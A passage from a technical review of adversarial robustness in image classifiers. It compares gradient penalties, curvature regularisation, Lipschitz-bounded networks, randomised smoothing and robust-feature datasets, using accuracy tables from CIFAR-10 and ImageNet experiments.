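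| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing the activation function adds one or two points to adversarial training and more than 23 to the penalty.

The choice of activation function matters because gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight, and the penalty is itself made of derivatives. Consider one ReLU unit, $\max(0,\,w^\top x+b)$. Its gradient with respect to the picture is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. One way to flatten the network at this picture is to lower $b$ until the unit switches off. But as $b$ falls, the unit's gradient stays at $w$ until it jumps to zero, so the derivative of the penalty doesn't show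 that lowering $b$ would help. With GeLU, the slope changes gradually between zero and one, so the derivative does show which way to move $b$.

The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, which suggests that a good solution may exist but training failed to find it. Adversarial training did find a robust ReLU network with the same architecture. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used ReLU and trained successfully, possibly because a difference in loss over a short step does change when a unit switches somewhere along the step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, even with smooth activations, training crashed if the learning rate started too high or did not adapt to the size of the gradients. At least some of the penalty's poor results were therefore due to optimisation problems, and those results are weak evidence about the limits of smoothing.

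### The slope at the picture and the curvature around it

The gap between the penalty and adversarial training widens with the budget, from 0.42 points at 1/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It might be wider at the smaller budgets if the adversarial training had used those budgets too. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap keeps growing beyond 4/255 but stays below ten points up to 32/255.

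This is what we should expect from a method that controls the slope only at the clean picture. There, the two robust networks have almost the same slope and curvature. The l2 norm of the loss gradient averages 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with roughly a million after ordinary training. As the picture moves in the direction of an attack, the gradient and the curvature both grow faster in the penalised network, and it ends up with the higher loss.

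Training on FGSM examples has the same first-order approximation as the gradient penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network this way, it was about as robust as the penalised network until epoch 43, after which its robustness to PGD collapsed. At epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but under 10% under 100-step PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the end of a single step, and a sufficiently curved network can have a low loss there and a high loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget. The penalised network did not develop this fault, even though nothing in the penalty's formula prevents it.

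Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, made curvature the main object of study. Suppose the loss is locally quadratic, with gradient $g$ and largest curvature ν, and that it has to rise by $c$ before the prediction changes. They proved that the smallest successful l2 perturbation has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

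With $\|g\| = c = 1$, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to zero and is 0.5 when ν = 4. An attacker may therefore have to move the input twice as far for one network as for another with the same margin and gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning sharply reduces curvature, and asked whether the reduction causes robustness or merely accompanies it. To test this, they fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on clean pictures with a penalty on the change in the gradient over a short step. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, against 43.7% for adversarial training, and a wider network reached 41.4% against 45.8%. A gradient-free attack on the wider network did no better than PGD, so masking is again unlikely. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) later used bounds on a network's curvature both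 to certify a safe radius and as a penalty during training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on new pictures gets worse as adversarial training continues.

Curvature may look like an alternative to gradient size, but a curvature penalty limits the gradient too. A function that is never negative and whose curvature is at most ν satisfies

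$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|^2 \le 2\nu\,\ell(x),$$

because a steeper slope would take it below zero before it could level out. The cross-entropy loss is never negative, so a network with low curvature and a low loss must have a small loss gradient. The success of the curvature penalty is thus further evidence that lowering sensitivity is enough for robustness, by a slightly different route.

*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that robust networks are simply more linear. It measures how far a picture can be moved in a random direction before a network's internal representation departs from its linear prediction by more than 10%. In ResNet-50s adversarially trained with l2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, this happened at a typical pixel change of 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels (out of 255), about the same as without adversarial training. The length of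 the linear prediction, however, shrank by a factor of about 40. Beyond the point of departure, the most robust network's representation moved up to 26 times as far as its gradient predicted.

These findings are compatible with low absolute curvature, since a slight bend is large relative to a slope of nearly zero. They also concern changes in the representation, rather than the loss, along random directions. But they are a reason not to use the gradient at an image to measure how strongly a robust network responds to realistically sized perturbations.

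### The gradient moves to the edges

If the penalty only made the network less sensitive, the gradient would shrink but keep its pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked this by comparing the edges in each picture with a saliency map, which records how strongly the score of the target class depends on each pixel. They correlated the logarithm of this map with the logarithm of the edge strength. Shrinking a gradient uniformly lowers all its logarithms by the same amount, so it does not change the correlation.

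The average correlation was −0.45 in the ordinary network and +0.56 in the penalised one. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat regions such as sky and plain backgrounds, and the penalised network was most sensitive along edges. The adversarially trained network's correlation was also +0.56, matching the penalised network's to four decimal places. Both robust networks' gradients are perceptually aligned, meaning they look like line drawings of the picture, whereas the ordinary network's look like noise.

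The two robust networks differ in at least two ways. The adversarially trained network has much smaller gradients in the green channel, for unknown reasons, and penalising green more heavily did not help the gradient-penalised network. On misclassified images, the adversarially trained network's loss gradients are consistently large, while many of the gradient-penalised network's are small.

Penalising large input gradients was enough to make the network robust. But the pattern of the gradients also changed, so as far as gradients reveal features, the network's features changed too. The experiment therefore does not show that smoothing produces robustness without a change in features.

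### Why a penalty on size would change the pattern

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of the data. Among all possible arrangements of pixels, real pictures form a thin, curved surface, or manifold. At any picture, some small changes stay on the surface, such as making a wing slightly longer, while most changes, such as adding random noise, leave it. The gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, and the squared norms of the parts add up, so the training objective becomes

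$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2.$$

The training pictures all lie on the surface, so the network's scores must vary along it to tell them apart. Reducing the on-surface part of the gradient therefore eventually raises the loss, while reducing the off-surface part does not. As a result, a penalty that treats all directions alike removes mostly off-surface sensitivity, and the remaining gradient points along the surface, towards other possible pictures. If the on-surface part has length 1 and the off-surface part has length 3, removing the off-surface part shrinks the gradient from 3.2 to 1 without changing how the network responds to real variation between pictures.

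Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small noise, a function is relatively insensitive to off-surface noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface. They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of several kinds of robust training, including the gradient penalty. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them.

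With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the data manifold than to noise on it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity barely changed. With still more regularisation, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. Perceptual alignment, measured by comparing the networks' gradients with those of an image-generating model, was greatest at intermediate levels of regularisation. All the training methods showed the same pattern.

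Not everything on the surface matters for the label. The background varies between animal photographs, but a perfect classifier would ignore it if it carried no information about the animal. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradients of such a classifier lie only in the parts of the picture informative about the class. When they added an irrelevant letter A to pictures of handwritten digits, a robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the contrast was much stronger than in an ordinary network. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training makes deep networks insensitive to changes off the surface.

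This account is closer to smoothing than to the features explanation of Ilyas and colleagues. A non-robust feature in their sense predicts the label on clean pictures, so it must vary along the surface. Off-surface sensitivity doesn't help classify clean pictures, so removing it alone should not reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points, which suggests that the penalty also removed something useful. The CIFAR-10 measurements don't show what that was. An autoencoder with limited capacity reconstructs the main content of a picture and discards the faintest textures, so a faint but predictive texture would count as off the surface. Part of the sensitivity that Srinivas and colleagues saw disappear may therefore have been sensitivity to non-robust features.

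Helland and VanHoudnos assign the same two roles to two terms in the training objective. To first order, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss, which orients the decision boundary between the classes, plus a penalty on the gradient norm, which smooths the function around each picture. They argue that recognisable gradients need both terms. To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 by several methods, then altered random noise, with no limit on the size of the change, until each network assigned it to a chosen class. Training with the gradient penalty led to images with tyres, antlers and masts, and adversarial training led to clearer ones. An ordinary network produced little that a person could recognise.

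Helland and VanHoudnos meant two of their networks to show smoothing without orientation, but neither is a good test. One was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a separate penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. They made this penalty 10,000 times as heavy as the loss, and the network labelled every picture a ship, so it was perfectly smooth but had learned nothing. The other was trained with defensive distillation and produced mostly unrecognisable patterns. But distillation mainly rescales the outputs, which does not lower relative sensitivity. The vanishing gradients in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments illustrate this rescaling. The distinction between the smoothing and orientation terms is still useful. In the linear example, the fixed average margin corresponds to the orientation term.

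### Constraining the direction and not the size

In the reverse experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on clean images, adding a term that rewards alignment between the gradient of a class score and the map of edge strengths. The term is a cosine similarity, so it constrains the gradient's pattern but not its size. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieves. They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

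That depends partly on how the size of the gradient changed, which the paper doesn't report. Its appendices give gradient norms for the ordinary, penalised and adversarially trained networks, but not for the edge-regularised one. Relative sensitivity must have fallen somewhat, since robustness nearly implies it. The experiment can show that low relative sensitivity may result from constraining the gradient's pattern without explicitly constraining its size.

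The choice of target complicates even this reading. The edge map depends only on the picture, so it is the same for every class. The prediction depends on the differences between class scores, and if the gradients of two scores both point along the edge map, much of the gradient of their difference can cancel. For example, if two gradients each have length 10, their difference has length about 14 when they are orthogonal and zero when they point the same way. Aligning the gradients of all the scores with the edge map could therefore directly make the top class's lead less sensitive to changes in the input, without the network relying on edges as evidence for any class. The correlations are consistent with some cancellation. In the edge-regularised network, the correlation with edges is +0.61 for the saliency map but only +0.39 for the loss gradient, which depends on differences between class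 scores. In the other two robust networks, the two correlations are almost equal.

In one failed variant, which aligned the loss gradient with the edges, training made no progress. Another aligned the saliency map with the edges. It trained successfully and its gradients were concentrated on edges, but the network was not robust. A saliency map ignores signs, and the network had met the target with gradients that flipped between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. High sensitivity at the edges is therefore not enough for robustness. The successful version also made the gradient vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, which rules out reliance on fine, noise-like patterns.

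In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) trained a student network on clean pictures so that its loss gradients resembled those of an adversarially trained teacher instead of edges. The objective included the squared difference between the two networks' gradients and a term from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's. With a teacher from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes, the best CIFAR-10 student had 43.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255, against 45.3% for adversarial training. The student's clean accuracy was slightly higher.

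This experiment is a weaker test of gradient direction than it appears, because both terms also depend on gradient size. The squared difference is zero only when the gradients match in length as well as direction, and a discriminator can easily learn to recognise a gradient that is too large. Chan and colleagues proved that their discriminator term is minimised when the two gradients are equal. A student that matches a robust teacher's gradients therefore inherits their small size along with their pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, removing the discriminator reduced robustness more than removing the squared difference. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 21.7% with both terms, 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator.

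Results with one of the teachers make it doubtful that the method passes on robust features of the task. Chan and colleagues took a robust classifier of handwritten digits, retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, and used it to teach a much larger network. The teacher classified only 33% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0.12% under 20-step PGD, so it contained little robust information about these classes. The student still reached 43.5% under the same attack, which fits the idea that it became generally less sensitive to small input changes. That figure is probably too high, because the student's accuracy fell from 63.6% with five PGD steps to 56.9% with ten and 43.5% with twenty, with no sign of levelling off. Another student in the same paper, with a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, fell from 32.4% at twenty steps to 18.7% at a hundred.

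## Networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound, and classifiers averaged over noise

The gradient penalty flattens a network at its training pictures but doesn't guarantee flatness elsewhere. Two other methods do provide a guarantee. The first builds the network from layers that can't amplify a change in their input. The second replaces the network's prediction with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Neither method specifies which patterns the network should use, so both show how much robustness smoothness provides on its own.

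### Layers that cannot amplify a change

If one layer can at most double a change in its input and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. For an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large to be a useful bound. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound above 600 million, even if the network's true constant is much smaller. But if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the whole network does too.

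A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the most it can stretch a vector in the l2 norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Dividing the matrix by that value gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. But directions with smaller singular values then shrink at every layer, and a deep network loses much of its signal. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, instead make all the singular values equal to 1. In its simplest form, their algorithm repeatedly replaces each singular value $s$ by $s\,(1+\tfrac12(1-s^2))$, which takes 0.8 to 0.944 and then to 0.995.

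ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it blocks the gradient whenever a unit is off. Anil and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network with constrained layers has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it can't compute even an absolute value. They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts a layer's outputs in small groups, so that the pair (3, −1) becomes (−1, 3). Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the gradient's norm, and it is nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

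In such a network, the margin gives a certified radius. Suppose the vector of all class scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$ in l2 norm. The attacker does best by lowering the correct score and raising a rival's by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ each. The lead therefore falls by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and no perturbation shorter than

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change a correct prediction. (The factor was 2 earlier because the bound there applied to each score separately.) Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Papers on certification usually use an l2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, on CIFAR-10. With $L = 1$, this requires a margin of 0.2.

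### The bound leaves the decision boundary free

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that a network this smooth can still separate difficult classes. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions.

They also proved that, for two classes, any decision boundary is the decision boundary of some 1-Lipschitz function whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because moving a picture by some distance can't change its distance to the boundary by more than that. Its certificate is exact, because its absolute value is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But replacing a classifier with this function doesn't move the boundary, so the adversarial examples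 stay the same. If a classifier's boundary runs close to most photographs because it relies on faint textures, the signed distance to that boundary satisfies the Lipschitz bound but has tiny margins.

Béthune and colleagues also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, which no feature can predict on new pictures. One network classified 99.8% of the training pictures correctly, and 91% with a certificate at 36/255. Its accuracy on new pictures was 1%, which is chance. So a network can have provably low relative sensitivity at nearly all its training pictures without having learned any feature that generalises.

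### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

Unlike an ordinary network, one with a fixed bound can't push the cross-entropy loss towards zero just by scaling up its scores, so the margin that the loss demands becomes important. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues use the loss

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau\,y f(x)}\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score and τ is the temperature. (Many papers divide by the temperature instead, so their values run the other way.) At a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.64 if τ = 1, and widening the margin still reduces it noticeably. If τ = 256, the loss is already below $10^{-11}$, and training concentrates on pictures that are misclassified or very close to the boundary. A high temperature therefore favours accuracy, and a low one favours wide margins.

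When τ is small, the loss is approximately $\log 2 - \tau y f(x)/2$. Training then maximises the average margin, even if it misclassifies some pictures to increase the margin on others. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time on classes that don't overlap.

They trained a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures and measured its certified accuracy and its accuracy under PGD attack at the same l2 budgets. The figures are in per cent.

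| τ | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | PGD, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | PGD, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

As the temperature τ falls from 8 to 0.25, certified accuracy at the larger budget rises from 2.0% to 29.7%, but accuracy under PGD falls slightly. Lowering τ therefore mostly increases how much robustness can be proved. At high temperatures, the network is much flatter near the images, relative to its margins, than its global Lipschitz bound implies.

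*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit the link between temperature and smoothness. Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ inside the loss is the same as training a τ-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss, so one can fix either the temperature or the Lipschitz bound and tune the other. However, rescaling the scores after training does not change the certified radius.

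Calibration experiments by Chiron and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant used in training does more than rescale the output. A network is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 and found that multiplying its scores by about 1.85 calibrated it best. If the constant only set the scale, training with a constant of 1.85 should have given a calibrated network, but the best constant was about 32. They attribute the gap mainly to the greater accuracy of the network with the looser bound, which had let training find a different function. They write that the constraint alters the learned features, but they did not measure features directly.

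### Faint features under a Lipschitz bound

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained a 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two values of a constant $t$. Before computing the loss, they divided the network's scores by their standard deviation plus $t$. With $t = 0$, the network had 93.2% clean accuracy, close to an ordinary network's, and 0% certified accuracy at 36/255. With $t = 0.1$, its clean accuracy was 76.8% and its certified accuracy was 61.7%.

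The two networks have the same layers and the same Lipschitz bound. But at $t = 0$ the loss doesn't depend on the size of the scores, which cancels the bound's effect, so training doesn't reward wider margins. At $t = 0.1$ small scores stay small, so the network has to spread its scores to lower the loss. The 0% result shows that the bound alone doesn't make a network certifiably robust. It doesn't prove that every picture has an adversarial example within the budget, because certificates can be loose.

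Prach and Lampert offer a simple model of why robustness is harder to learn. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates equal to +1 or −1 at random, and the label is some function φ of them. The last coordinate is δ times the label, for a tiny δ. A classifier that reads only the sign of the last coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase this coordinate with a perturbation of length δ. The other coordinates also determine the label, and no perturbation shorter than 1 can flip their signs. But φ can be any function, so a learner has to see each combination of these coordinates to learn its label.

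With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 23 coordinates, which gives about 4.2 million combinations of the large ones. The learner has seen at most 1.2% of these and can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible φ, is at most 50.6%. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the amount of data needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The non-robust score is the last coordinate, which is 1-Lipschitz, so a Lipschitz bound doesn't rule it out, and only a loss that requires a margin well above δ would.

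To look for the same structure in real pictures, they split CIFAR-10 into its 3,072 principal components, which are fixed pixel patterns ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They then trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on pictures containing only some of these components. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network: test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, training | 1-Lipschitz network: certified, test |
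|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |

The faint components carry 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network using only these reaches 85% accuracy. Adding them to the first 16 components raises the network's accuracy from 43% to 86%, but raises certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%. A network that has to keep wide margins under a Lipschitz bound can make little use of the faint components. They are non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and Prach and Lampert found them without looking at any network's gradient.

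This supports the view that smoothing works partly by selecting features, but it is not direct proof, because each network trained on its own version of the pictures. The table shows which components are sufficient for a certificate, but a network trained on whole pictures might combine them differently.

When Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network for long enough without altering the pictures, it could certify almost all the training pictures, even for perturbations of length 1. It did much worse on the test set, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the low certified accuracy on new pictures. Doubling the training data added about five percentage points to certified test accuracy. The difficulty under a Lipschitz bound seems to be finding strong features that generalise.

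### Saliency maps: the bound or the loss?

*On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) compares networks' saliency maps with maps of the regions that people consider important in ImageNet pictures. It uses a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the typical agreement between people. A 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 scored 0.54 and a larger version 0.57, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.33. Even a ResNet-50 trained to match human maps scored only 0.44. The 1-Lipschitz networks had lower clean accuracy (67% and 70%, against 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50).

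Serrurier and colleagues use a loss that combines a hinge term, which penalises margins below a target, with a term from optimal transport. For two classes, an optimal transport plan pairs the pictures of one class with those of the other to minimise the average distance within pairs. They proved that if a 1-Lipschitz function minimises this loss exactly, its gradient at a picture points along the line joining the picture to its partner, so the gradient looks like the difference between two real pictures. Following that line also leads to the nearest adversarial example, at least when the classes are separate.

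This theorem needs both the bound and the loss. Without the bound, a network can lower the transport term without limit by scaling up its scores, so nobody can test the loss alone. Researchers could test the bound with a different loss, such as cross-entropy at a high temperature, but Serrurier and colleagues compared their networks only with unconstrained ones, which also differed in their activation functions and normalisation layers.

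There is some evidence that the transport term isn't essential. Anil and colleagues reported interpretable gradients in Lipschitz networks for handwritten digits, and the classification loss they describe is a hinge loss. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues gave the hinge term 500 times the weight of the transport term, though they acknowledge that changing a picture along the gradient gave less convincing results there than on simpler datasets. But cross-entropy at a low temperature approaches the transport loss, so the losses differ partly in degree. The most likely explanation is the bound combined with any loss that encourages wide margins. The bound alone is probably not enough, since Prach and Lampert's network with $t = 0$ had the bound and still behaved much like an ordinary network.

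An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.33, the same as the ordinary one. Its adversarial training was probably mild, because its clean accuracy was 74.8%, far above the 59% that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained with adversarial training at 4/255. The result is therefore only weak evidence that robustness doesn't bring gradients closer to human judgements.

In another test, Serrurier and colleagues used pictures with a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, so they knew which half was informative. Of the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients, 42.5% fell on the uninformative half in an ordinary network, compared with under 1% in both their own robust network and an adversarially trained one.

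### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. In the procedure described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), the researcher first trains a base classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. To classify a new picture, the researcher draws many noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each and takes the most common answer. The true vote share of that answer is unknown, so the researcher computes a lower bound that almost certainly holds. If this bound is one half or less, the method abstains. Otherwise it certifies an l2 radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

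They proved that the vote can't change within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If σ = 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58.

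Among base classifiers with the same share of correct votes, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation loses its majority soonest. If it correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies, the picture lies 1.28σ from the boundary, and moving the picture that far toward the boundary reduces the share to one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

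The formula has the same form as the Lipschitz certificate. With two classes, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ acts as a score that changes by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$, so its Lipschitz constant is $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. More noise lowers the constant but also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers the vote share and therefore the margin.

### Voting when the features stay fixed

The smoothed classifier's accuracy depends on how well the base classifier labels noisy pictures. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has an l2 length of about 14, which is 28 times the standard attack budget of 0.5. If an ordinarily trained network misclassifies most of these noisy copies, the smoothed classifier gives a wrong answer or abstains, even if the network was right about the original. The procedure therefore includes training the base network on noisy pictures.

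In the two-dimensional Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary training gave a linear classifier with weights of (1, 20), mostly on the fainter direction. Noise is as likely to raise this classifier's score as to lower it, so the majority answer is always the answer on the original input. Voting without changing the base classifier therefore leaves every prediction and every adversarial example unchanged, and the certified radius is just the distance to the original boundary.

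Training on noisy inputs changes the classifier. With σ = 0.25, the noise raises the two variances from 1 and 0.01 to 1.0625 and 0.0725, and the best weights become (0.94, 2.76), which removes most of the weight on the faint direction.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (l2 budget 0.285) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 38% |
| Ordinary training, then voting | 98.7% | 38% |
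| Training on noise, with or without voting | 93.6% | 75% |

All the robustness in this model comes from training on noise, which reweights the features much as robust training did, and the vote adds only the certificate.

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so taking a majority vote over noisy copies of an image can make them more robust even without retraining. If a thin sliver of the wrong class passes close to the image, few noisy copies land in it, and the rest outvote them. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this effect as smoothing out jagged regions of the boundary. In such cases, smoothing improves robustness without changing the features, provided that the features still identify the class despite the noise.

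Researchers have nevertheless obtained better certificates by changing the base classifier. According to the same overview, adding adversarial training to randomised smoothing gave the largest certified l2 radii at the time. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) raised certified robustness by penalising the largest singular values of the weight matrices.

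Denoised smoothing changes the features of the combined system even though the classifier's weights stay fixed. The method, which *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) presents as a way to avoid training the base model from scratch, places a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser can't restore detail that the noise has obscured, so the classifier no longer receives its faintest evidence.

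### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Papers often report certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 36/255 and accuracy under attack at an l2 budget of 0.5, which is 3.5 times as large, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Chiron and colleagues use these two budgets in their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, given here in per cent.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
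|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | none | 0.28 |
| Lipschitz bound 128 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |
| Lipschitz bound 32 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| Lipschitz bound 4 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| Lipschitz bound 1 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| LiST, wide margins | 76.93 | 63.06 | 53.04 |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | none | 61.88 |

LiST adjusts the bound during training until the network is calibrated, and this version also demands a larger lead for the correct class.

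We can still compare the figures at a matched budget, because accuracy under attack cannot fall when the budget shrinks. At 36/255, the network with a bound of 128 should get at least 32.76% under AutoAttack, but its certificate covers only 0.77% of pictures. The certificate is much tighter for the network with a bound of 4, whose accuracy under attack must lie between the certified 62.12% and the clean 78.17%. Prach and Lampert cite a higher certified accuracy at this budget, 78.1%, for a 1-Lipschitz network trained with a million extra generated pictures.

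The AutoAttack column gives every network's accuracy under attack at the same budget. Lipschitz bounds raise this accuracy from almost zero to as much as 53% without any adversarial examples in training, which is strong evidence that smoothing can produce robustness. But tightening the bound from 4 to 1 lowers accuracy under attack, because the network can no longer keep wide enough margins on many pictures. The network with a bound of 32 has nearly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one but is 20 points less accurate under attack. This is probably because a global bound limits the slope everywhere, whereas adversarial training flattens the network only around its training pictures and lets it be steep between classes.

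## Training on images that keep only robust features

Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that, as far as possible, only robust features predicted the label. Gradient penalties and Lipschitz bounds, by contrast, constrain the network. They then trained a network on the altered images in the ordinary way, with no attacks and no gradient penalty. It was far more robust than a network trained on the original images, but far less robust than an adversarially trained one.

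### Building the robust dataset

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to determine which features to keep, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 against l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Its penultimate layer turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and its last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these numbers, so the entries of $g(x)$ are all the features that the teacher's decision uses.

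For each training picture $x$, they drew another training picture $x_0$ at random and used it as the starting point for

$$\min_{x_r\in[0,1]^n}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

Gradient descent changed the pixels of $x_0$ in 1,000 steps, each of l2 length 0.1, until the activations in the teacher's penultimate layer were close to those for $x$. The resulting image $x_r$ got the label of $x$.

Suppose $x$ is a ship and $x_0$ is a dog. The finished picture contains patterns that make the teacher's layer respond as it does to the ship. It may also contain leftover dog texture, but the picture for the next ship may start from a truck or a frog. Across the dataset, what is left of the starting images is uncorrelated with the labels, so using it doesn't help ordinary training. The method's weak point is its assumption that gradient descent on the teacher's features doesn't also bring in other features of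 the ship.

The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
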